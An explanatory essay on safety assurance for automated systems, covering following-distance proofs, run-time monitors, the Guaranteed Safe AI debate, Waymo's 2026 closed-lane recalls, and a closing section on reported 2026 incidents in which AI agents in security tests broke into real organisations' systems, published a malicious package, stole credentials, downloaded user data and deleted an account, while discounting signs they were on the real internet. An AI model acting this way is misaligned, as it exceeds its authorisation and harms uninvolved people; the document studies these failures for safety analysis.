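Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that under the worst-case assumption, an infinite $b_{\max}$, the rear car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, which "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". The last column below shows the effect on traffic in the earlier example, giving the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if all of them were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

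| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 6 | 10 | 50 m | 1,950 |
| 4 | 8 | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 6 | No limit | 95 m | 1,080 |
| 1 (ice) | 8 | 440 m | 240 |

Koopman and colleagues made a larger table for cars travelling at 25 metres per second. If both cars have good grip, the required gap is about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and there is no limit on the front car's braking, the required gap is 727 metres. Drivers would not accept that gap on a warm summer day, and other cars would presumably keep moving into it, making the following distance unsafe again.

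Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set the values, since these determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should make, including how hard the vehicle in front may brake, but leaves the numbers to developers and regulators. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), RSS rules can also be used in safety metrics and to decide who is liable for a crash.

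An agreed value for $b_{\max}$ is a good basis for assigning responsibility and lets critics examine the assumption, but it does not limit how hard cars can brake. If regulators set $b_{\max}$ at 8 and the front car brakes at 10, the car behind can still crash, though it may not be at fault.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills. Engineers prove the following distance separately for each part, using the worst values within it, and the car switches between parts as conditions change. It could keep 40 metres on a dry road and slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hasn't detected any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the car could switch to a part in which a child may run out after the ball.

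Each proof is then exact within its limits, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right part. This is an improvement, because engineers can study that selection on its own and the car can use prior knowledge about bridges and balls. But the selection has no proof, and a car that mistakes black ice for a wet road will apply a valid proof to the wrong conditions. The car also can't use knowledge about bridges unless somebody thought to include it.

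### Proving a property for a whole set of models

The following-distance proof does not depend on predicting how the front car will brake. It assumes only a limit on the braking and holds for every pattern of braking within that limit. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic because it contains a set of possibilities without probabilities. If the proof instead used probabilities to average over journeys, many ordinary journeys could outweigh a rare disaster.

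Engineers can treat other unknowns in the same way. If they know only that the rear car's braking is between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, they can require a proof for the whole range instead of finding the exact value. In this case they need to check only the lowest value, which gives the 79-metre gap. The proof holds even if the braking varies during the stop, as long as it never falls below 4.

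Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the general form of such an argument for an emergency braking system $EB$. Let $S$ be the set of known safe states, with braking distances and other cars' positions included in the description. The engineers have to show that

$$EB(S) \subseteq S$$

so that braking from any state in $S$ leads only to other states in $S$. Rueß and Burton add that this is hard on open roads, where ontological uncertainty leaves gaps in the specification and conditions change over time.

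The real value may therefore lie outside the range. Engineers can guard against that by widening the range, with the drawback shown in the table above. A missing variable is harder to guard against. If a model assumed that the pull of Schiaparelli's parachute was steady, widening its range of strengths would not have added the fluctuations that occurred. Likewise, a model of two cars in one lane can allow for every possible braking strength and still leave out a third car that cuts in between them.

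### Checking the model while the car drives

Another approach is to base the proof on an assumption and check during the journey that it still holds. One kind of run-time monitor uses the RSS gap itself. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes a car that is normally controlled by a complex driving system, perhaps a neural network. When the gap becomes unsafe, a decision module switches control to a simple program that carries out the proper response, then switches back once the gap is comfortably safe.

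The advantage of this arrangement is that nobody needs to verify the complex system. But the decision module calculates the gap from $b_{\min}$. If the engineers have entered 6 and the brakes can deliver only 4, the module will accept 39 metres as safe for as long as the car drives.

ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, tests the model itself. As Strauss and Mitsch explain, it starts from a proof of the form

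$$A \rightarrow [\alpha]P$$

This means that if conditions $A$ hold at the start, then property $P$ holds after every run of the model $\alpha$. $A$ includes a safe initial gap, $\alpha$ describes the cars' controls and motion, and $P$ is that the cars have not collided. The car measures its state twice, a short time apart, and the monitor checks whether any run of $\alpha$ could lead from the first measurement to the second. If so, the proof applies to what has just happened. Theorem proving beforehand reduces this check to arithmetic, so the car only has to insert its measurements.

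When the rear car is carrying out a proper response, its speed should fall by at least 0.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second. If it falls by only 0.4, no run of the model fits the measurements, and the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies.

By then the car is 39 metres behind a vehicle that is braking hard, and it is already braking as hard as it can. The monitor could not have detected the problem earlier, because in ordinary traffic the car seldom brakes at more than 2 metres per second squared, which brakes limited to 4 can still deliver. A monitor compares the model with what the car has done, so it cannot confirm a limit that the car has not approached. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes from time to time, though they acknowledge that more work is needed to keep the burden of testing acceptable.

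Measurement error is another difficulty. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second, two readings a tenth of a second apart can misstate the braking by 1 metre per second squared. A monitor strict enough to catch a moderate loss of grip would therefore also raise false alarms. The monitor also compares only the quantities in the model, so it misses the same variables the model does.

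In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related point about robots controlled by large general-purpose models. Filters that block dangerous movements rely on a predefined set of unsafe states and a sufficiently accurate model of how the robot moves. They can prevent collisions, but they cannot infer that handing somebody a knife may be dangerous. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend separate safeguards, some to check the robot's plan and others to check its movements.

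### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same combination of models, proofs and monitors for AI systems far more capable than a car's software. The design has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI meets the specification in that model. In the driving example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the braking limits, the specification is that the cars do not collide, and the verifier is KeYmaera X.

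Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification, but they do not expect it to be a perfect copy of the world. The model can represent incomplete knowledge as Bayesian or Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns probabilities to the possibilities. Knightian uncertainty applies where nobody has a sound basis for probabilities, so the verifier has to check every possibility in a set. They suggest Knightian uncertainty for human behaviour, since an accurate model of a person would have to be about as capable as that person.

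Dalrymple and colleagues also rank approaches by the quality of the world model. The lowest level has no world model and relies on whatever the AI learned in training. The next levels are an opaque learned simulator, then learned models of cause and effect, then such models after experts have fully audited them. The level above these uses models that someone has proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model, because the proof holds in all possible worlds. They acknowledge that even the physics-based level is limited, because physical laws do not determine starting conditions. Somebody still has to find out what human cells are made of, or whether the road is icy.

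A small calculation illustrates how a guarantee could reflect doubts about the model. Suppose a proof shows that the AI is safe in the model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The AI is then safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At ten steps per second, an hour has 36,000 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the probability is at least 96%.

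$\varepsilon$ is hard to estimate. The formula and the proof do not supply its value, which has to come from experience of the conditions in which the AI will work. Engineers who have driven only on dry, level roads might in good faith put it at one in a million, but on a wet descent their model may be wrong throughout every emergency stop.

### Objections and replies

In a 2024 critique, the software engineer Andrew Dickson argues that engineers' models of the physical world are too rough and short-lived to support strong guarantees. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve human bodies and societies, for which nobody has adequate models or enough data. He expects AI to help find proofs long before it helps build such models. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, the buyer would still have to establish that the actual machine is the one the proof describes.

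Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology and quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do now.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied to both men. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is inexact, but if the temperature stays below 50, anything proved from that limit holds. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. The 79-metre gap is a sound overapproximation for any car that can brake at 4 m/s² or more.

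For viruses, she proposes checking whether any viral protein could get the virus into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee requires a complete simulation, and it works if the list of routes is complete. The test would not cover a sequence that causes harm without entering human cells as a virus, for instance by enabling a bacterium to make a toxin. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested in a comment on Ammann's post that DNA machines should make only sequences on an approved list. A biosafety board would be responsible for what is on the list, and a proof could establish that the machine keeps to it. This is much easier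 to prove because the proof doesn't have to cover the biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They are right that explicit assumptions are easier to check. Koopman and colleagues, for example, could critique the formula because its braking limits are explicit. But the comparison with other methods is not quite fair, because a road test can reveal a false belief that nobody wrote down.

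One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the original paper took shape, called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He supported run-time monitoring but said it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is too strong, because a monitor checks some of the conditions the guarantee depends on, as ModelPlex does for the brakes. But his remark is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than a conditional proof can establish.

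The two sides are closer on scope than their exchange suggests. Ammann thinks the approach best suits fields that scientists understand well and in which small causes do not have unpredictable effects. She gives electrical grids and supply chains as examples, and thinks the approach is unpromising for chatbots. The two sides still disagree about whether a bound can be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful in the more dangerous fields. The safe following distance on a road ranges from 40 to 727 metres, depending on how much the engineers know about the surface, and nobody has yet produced comparable figures for a virus.

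### Results up to 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Ammann now leads it. Its original aim was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in physical systems and businesses. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that training special ones for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had become a formally verified firewall.

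In 2026 the programme dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects in its place, with £22 million of funding. The first round on physical systems continues to its scheduled end. One of its teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

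ARIA's main stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of protecting computer networks, though the critics could take it as a concession that the physical world was too hard to model. The change means the critics still lack the demonstration they asked for, a strong guarantee for a powerful AI acting in a complicated physical setting. Software is also an easier case, because engineers can verify many of the assumptions that a proof about it relies on.

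Finding proofs has become much easier. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI's success rate at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Dickson expected this kind of progress, and his doubts about modelling do not depend on how hard proofs are to find. Ammann replies that AI can also help people write the models. It could search accident reports for hazards that a model leaves out, or detect that a following-distance proof has no variable for ice. This help would not settle whether the resulting model is good enough to support a safety claim, a question that researchers at the University of York have raised about AI systems that rely on learned world models.

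The programme's current plan addresses this problem. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit. ARIA is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. For the car with weak brakes, such a tool would have to prompt somebody to check where the figure of 6 metres per second squared came from, and then to test the brakes on a wet hill.

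## Waymo and closed freeways: what hundreds of millions of miles can show

A proof about following distance depends on somebody knowing how well the brakes grip. A company with a large fleet can also count how often its cars crash. The count reflects everything the cars met on the road, including conditions nobody wrote down.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel. By its own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In 2026 its cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, including 11 times after Waymo had recalled the cars to fix the problem.

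### The events of 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, as James (2025) reported in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*. The table's April to June dates come from Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The later dates come from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), from Waymo's statements and from press accounts of a second notice.

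| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee starts reviewing the entries, and restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee meets again and restricts freeway driving |
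| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | The cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a nationwide pause |
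| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars, which were all the cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns the cars, so the recall amounted to a software update. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

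*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight entries into freeway closures between 1 October and 6 November. These presumably include the 5 November incident in which, according to the DMV, three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes.

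Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers cleared crash debris. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

A DMV spokesman told reporters that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, he said this was because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite the corrections Waymo had made after May. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars still make over half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

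The two recalls of 19 November each cover 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo had completed the update for that problem on 6 November.

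### What the software got wrong

In its June notice, Waymo says the software failed to recognise a construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to either fault or both.

The two faults need different fixes. A car that does not recognise a closed ramp may lack training examples. More photographs of cones would not help if the car recognises them but drives between them to get away from something else, because the fault is in how it ranks dangers.

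Waymo does not say how many cars had each fault, or identify the other hazards. The field for the cause was blank in both the first version of the notice, which NHTSA received on 17 June, and the July amendment. The notice also contains no freeway mileage or account of how Waymo tested the remedy before the cars started returning to freeways, nine days after the first updates.

Waymo knew about work zones. They were on the federal list of 28 competencies that it reproduced in 2017, so requirement-based tests would have included some. But a work zone can have almost any arrangement of signs, cones, lorries and flashing lights, and a car that handles the arrangements in the tests may still misjudge others.

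In some of Waymo's other recalls, the cars detected the hazard but responded wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing.

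The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. If the car dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the fault resembles the one in Uber's software, which discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's class. The published description is too short to confirm that the car did so.

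Like the problem with closed lanes, school-bus violations recurred after a remedy. Most of them occurred after Waymo said it had deployed its school-bus update, so NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed.

### The injury record

The 82% figure comes from a Waymo analysis of driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November. The analysis compares the company's injury crashes with those of comparable human drivers. Potter adds that Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

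Chance cannot explain a difference this large. Suppose human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles on the same streets (an invented figure). Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and an 82% reduction leaves 194. If crashes are independent, a count of 194 has a standard deviation of about 14 and a 95% range of roughly 167 to 221, so the reduction would lie between about 80% and 85%. The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt, because Waymo has to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same roads, and people do not report every minor crash.

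The entries into closed lanes are consistent with this record. None of the 24 caused a reported injury, and only the first 13 fall within the period of the analysis. Even if one in ten of those 13 had injured someone, the total in the example would have risen only from 194 to about 195.

But the average covers every mile, and few of those miles pass a closed freeway lane. For a road worker behind the cones, the relevant rate is how often cars that encounter a closure enter it. The public record shows that cars entered closures 24 times, but not how many closures they encountered. The rate would be one in 10,000 if the fleet encountered 240,000 closures, and one in 100 if it encountered 2,400.

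The entries also came in clusters, with the first 13 on three days. If they had been independent and scattered over the 48 days from 1 April to 18 May, the chance that all 13 would fall on three days or fewer would be less than one in a hundred billion. Cars with the same software probably encountered the same closures and made the same mistake. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare relative to the number of trips, but their dates suggest that they were connected.

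### What can be inferred from no events

If something has never happened in $n$ miles, a simple calculation limits how often it could be happening. Suppose events occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the rate were higher than $3/n$, the probability of at least one event would be above 95%. Statisticians therefore use $3/n$ as an upper limit with 95% confidence.

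Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which human drivers would have roughly 96 deaths.

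Waymo's mileage is now close to the lower of these figures, 275 million miles, but that is enough only if nobody has died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The result can therefore depend on whether an analyst counts a death in a crash that another driver caused. Even with no deaths, a record of this length could show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Injury crashes are dozens of times more common than deaths, so the same mileage is more than enough to compare injury rates.

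The same calculation applies to the closed lanes. With no injuries in 24 independent entries, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 12%. Independence is doubtful because cars that entered on the same day probably drove past the same workers. The 13 entries in April and May took place on three days. If each day counts as a single trial, the chance of an injury per day could be as high as 63%.

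### A few common hazards or many rare ones

A company can fix the software after each failure and keep driving, but Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a car safe enough. If rare kinds of event together account for a large share of the risk, a pattern called a heavy tail, each fix removes only a tiny part of it.

Suppose a car's software has 10 faults, each with a trigger that turns up once per million miles. Another car has 1,000 faults, each with a trigger that turns up once per 100 million miles. Both cars begin with the same total rate of one failure per 100,000 miles. If engineers permanently repair each fault the first time it causes a failure, the expected number of faults left after $n$ miles is

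$$K e^{-nr}$$

where $K$ is the original number of faults and $r$ is the rate at which each occurs. After 10 million miles, the first car has almost certainly lost all its faults, since each had ten chances on average to appear. The second car still has about $1{,}000 \times e^{-0.1}$, or 905. Its engineers have made about 95 repairs, and its failure rate has fallen by less than a tenth.

The table extends the example to Waymo's mileage and adds a case with even rarer faults. All three cars start with the same failure rate.

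| Faults at the start | Each occurs once per | Left after 10 million miles | Left after 100 million | Left after 270 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million miles | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 905 | 368 | 67 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion miles | 99,900 | 99,000 | 97,300 |

A fleet the size of Waymo's can therefore deal with faults that a small test programme could not. Driving 270 million miles and repairing the faults found removes 93% of the faults in the middle row, but less than 3% of those in the bottom row.

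The calculation assumes that every repair works. If each repair has only a 50% chance of working, a fault has to occur twice on average before it is fixed. The middle car then has 259 faults left after 270 million miles instead of 67. Waymo's experience with closed lanes and school buses suggests that allowing for failed repairs is realistic. The formula also leaves out any new faults that repairs introduce.

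Koopman's argument does not establish that real hazards are distributed this way. If most of the danger comes from a fairly small number of common situations, repairing failures as they occur will work well. A low crash rate is possible in either case, so we cannot tell from Waymo's average how its remaining faults are distributed.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Engineers can get some idea of the distribution from their own logs. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. They sort the recorded situations into kinds. If there are $N$ observations, and $N_1$ kinds have turned up exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

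$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

If an observation is the only one of its kind in the log, it would have been new had it come last. This is true of exactly $N_1$ of the $N$ observations. If they arrive in random order, each is equally likely to have been the last, so the probability that the last one was new is $N_1/N$.

In the first two examples above, each car encounters about 100 triggers in 10 million miles, so the total does not distinguish them. But the car with 10 common faults has encountered each trigger about ten times and almost none exactly once, so the estimated chance that its next trigger will be new is close to zero. The car with 1,000 rare faults has encountered about 90 triggers exactly once, so its estimated chance is about 90%. This agrees with the 905 faults out of 1,000 that have not yet appeared. The method works only if the fleet keeps logging each trigger after the repair, because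 otherwise no trigger would appear twice.

Waymo's recalls give a very crude estimate of the chance that the next recall will concern something new, which is 75%. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counts the June recall as the sixth. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) mentions earlier recalls over a towed vehicle, poles, school buses and floods, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* adds one over chains and gates. The November recalls bring the total to eight. Two of the eight concern closed freeway lanes, and the other six each concern a different subject. The estimate is the share of recalls whose subject has come up only once, or 6/8.

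Eight recalls are far too few for a precise estimate, and the result depends on how we group them. Counting poles, chains and gates together as fixed obstacles gives 4/8, or 50%. Neither figure suggests that Waymo is close to running out of new kinds of problem. The figures don't measure danger, since the next problem could be minor.

The choice of categories also affects how to interpret the autumn entries. If all lane closures count as one kind of situation, the June remedy failed. If each arrangement of signs and cones counts as a separate kind, the remedy may have worked on the arrangements from April and May, and the cars may have met different ones in October. The public descriptions are not detailed enough to tell which explanation is correct.

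### New roads, new cities and new software

All these estimates assume that future driving resembles past driving. The expected harm per mile is a sum over kinds of situation:

$$\lambda = \sum_i q_i p_i$$

Here $q_i$ is how often per mile the car encounters situation $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance that it causes harm there. A new city or type of road changes the $q_i$, and new software changes the $p_i$. Past mileage measures only the sum for the old conditions.

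Suppose a fleet has driven 268 million miles on city streets and 2 million on freeways, and enters a closed lane once per 100,000 freeway miles. That makes 20 entries, or one per 13.5 million miles overall. If freeways grow to a fifth of its driving, the overall rate rises 27-fold to one entry per 500,000 miles, even though the software is the same. ispace's decision to fly over a crater rim had a similar effect on its altitude filter.

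A new city can also contain situations that were absent from the old ones. The Good–Turing estimate from the old cities does not account for these, because the log from those cities is not a random sample of what the cars will meet in the new one. Separate figures for each city and type of road would reduce this problem, but each figure would be based on fewer miles. If the 2 million freeway miles in the example had produced no deaths, the 95% upper limit would be 150 deaths per 100 million miles, more than a hundred times the human average.

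Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that a strict statistical argument would require restarting the mileage count after every software update. That is usually more than is needed, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged and engineers can replay old recordings to check for changes. But replays cover only situations already recorded. Waymo's June update also changed how the car ranks construction zones against other hazards, so it could have altered the car's behaviour near both.

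Rare failures make it hard to tell whether an update has worked. From mid-November 2025 to 18 May 2026, Waymo's notice has entries for three days, or about one such day every two months. Press accounts of the second notice mention none between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October. If the remedy had done nothing and such days had continued at the same average rate, there would still have been about a 20% chance of seeing none in that period. This estimate is rough because the amount of freeway driving changed over the year, but three months without an entry would have been weak evidence that the remedy worked.

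### How far to rely on the fleet's record

Someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for a trip across town should still give the average a lot of weight. Unlike a list of known gaps or a proof, the average includes hazards that nobody has identified, in proportion to how often they have caused harm. In the earlier example, the fleet had 886 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Human drivers have gaps in their knowledge too, and keeping the fleet off the streets until engineers had closed all of its gaps would have meant more injury crashes.

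Operating a fleet also helps a company discover problems and fix them in every car. Waymo's committee was reviewing the Phoenix entries nine days after the first one, and in June the company updated every driverless car within two weeks. When a human driver learns from a mistake, other drivers do not automatically improve. Safety standards that require developers to monitor vehicles in service make use of this fleet-wide learning.

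The record is much less informative about rare events that affect many cars at once. Suppose a fleet has worked in ten cities for 300 days each and has never experienced an earthquake or a citywide failure of the mobile network. It may have driven hundreds of millions of miles, but it has only 3,000 city-days of evidence about how often such events occur. Under the $3/n$ rule, they could still occur as often as once per 1,000 city-days, or once every 100 days across the ten cities. The record contains no information about how the cars would behave during one.

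California's decision is therefore compatible with Waymo's figures. The DMV acted on a recurring failure in one kind of place, where workers on foot are at risk, and a low injury rate on city streets is little evidence that those workers are safe. Its order still allows Waymo to drive on city streets, where the company has most of its evidence.

Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Mileage would be a poor measure of this. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. The closures would have to differ, because 3,000 cars passing the same cones on the same night would provide little more evidence than one car. Waymo can collect some of these closures outside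 California with trained staff behind the wheel and stage others on a test track, but its engineers would have to think of the staged arrangements themselves.

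## AI agents that entered real systems during tests in 2026

Waymo's recall notice does not make clear whether its cars failed to recognise closed lanes or recognised them and prioritised something else. Researchers can study such questions more directly in agents built on language models, which write out their reasoning as they work. Researchers can also rerun an agent's task from any point with one fact changed and compare the results.

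In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Some of the models had instructions that described their surroundings wrongly, which suggests that missing knowledge caused the break-ins. Later experiments only partly support this explanation.

### Four tests with an open connection

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a model was working on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

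The results were:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted a user account.
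- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then broke into unrelated organisations' systems, and stopped after it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it later broke into an outsider's system.

### What the testers and the models did not know

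The testers wrongly believed that the exercises were isolated. Trying to reach a public website from inside the test would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic instead found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed some tests that also had internet access, so the fourth incident was not discovered until August. A wider search of 481 million records found no other case as severe. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

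The models had a different problem. Their instructions included the false premise that there was no internet access, which was one of the assumptions $W$ in Zave and Jackson's terms. An agent that reasoned correctly from this premise would conclude that every computer it could reach belonged to the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gave roughly this explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic revised it in September, writing that the company should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' own statements.

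### Evidence that the models discounted

Mythos 5 received many signs that it was on the real internet. To find out whether it could interpret them, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified the output as coming from a real system in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the output as part of the simulation, and for the rest, it didn't address whether the system was real.

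The research model spent longer on the question but made a similar error. It ran tests, some of which gave misleading results, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. In its original reasoning, the model judged that 31% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while separate copies of the model judged that 66% did.

An agent that wrongly believes its network is simulated should become less confident as contrary evidence arrives. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the network is real, and each observation is twice as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. After ten independent observations, the probability is 91%. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so no observation could count against it. But an agent that believes it is in a perfect replica also has to consider how unlikely it is that anyone built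 one for a test.

Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen close to zero.

### Supplying the missing fact

An agent may do harm because it lacks a relevant fact, because it has evidence of the fact but does not use it, or because it accepts the fact and acts anyway. Here, a language model accepts a fact if the fact appears in its reasoning or answers, whether or not the model has anything like concern for the people affected.

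The harmful action looks the same in all three cases, but giving the agent the missing fact and checking whether its behaviour changes can help to tell them apart. If the agent acted out of ignorance, it should stop. If it was overlooking evidence, one more clue may change little, but a statement too plain to overlook should stop it. If it acknowledges the fact and still acts, ignorance cannot be the explanation.

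Anthropic ran experiments of this type by editing the records and letting the models continue from there. When a replay lasted several steps, a Claude model simulated the responses.

| Model | Information added | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
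| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the network was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | about 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real | 86% (with a neutral sentence) | 0% |

Opus 4.7 described the company as real but wrongly assumed that the exercise gave it permission to attack. This was only partly ignorance, because whenever Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model answered that nobody had. Without being asked, it raised the lack of permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

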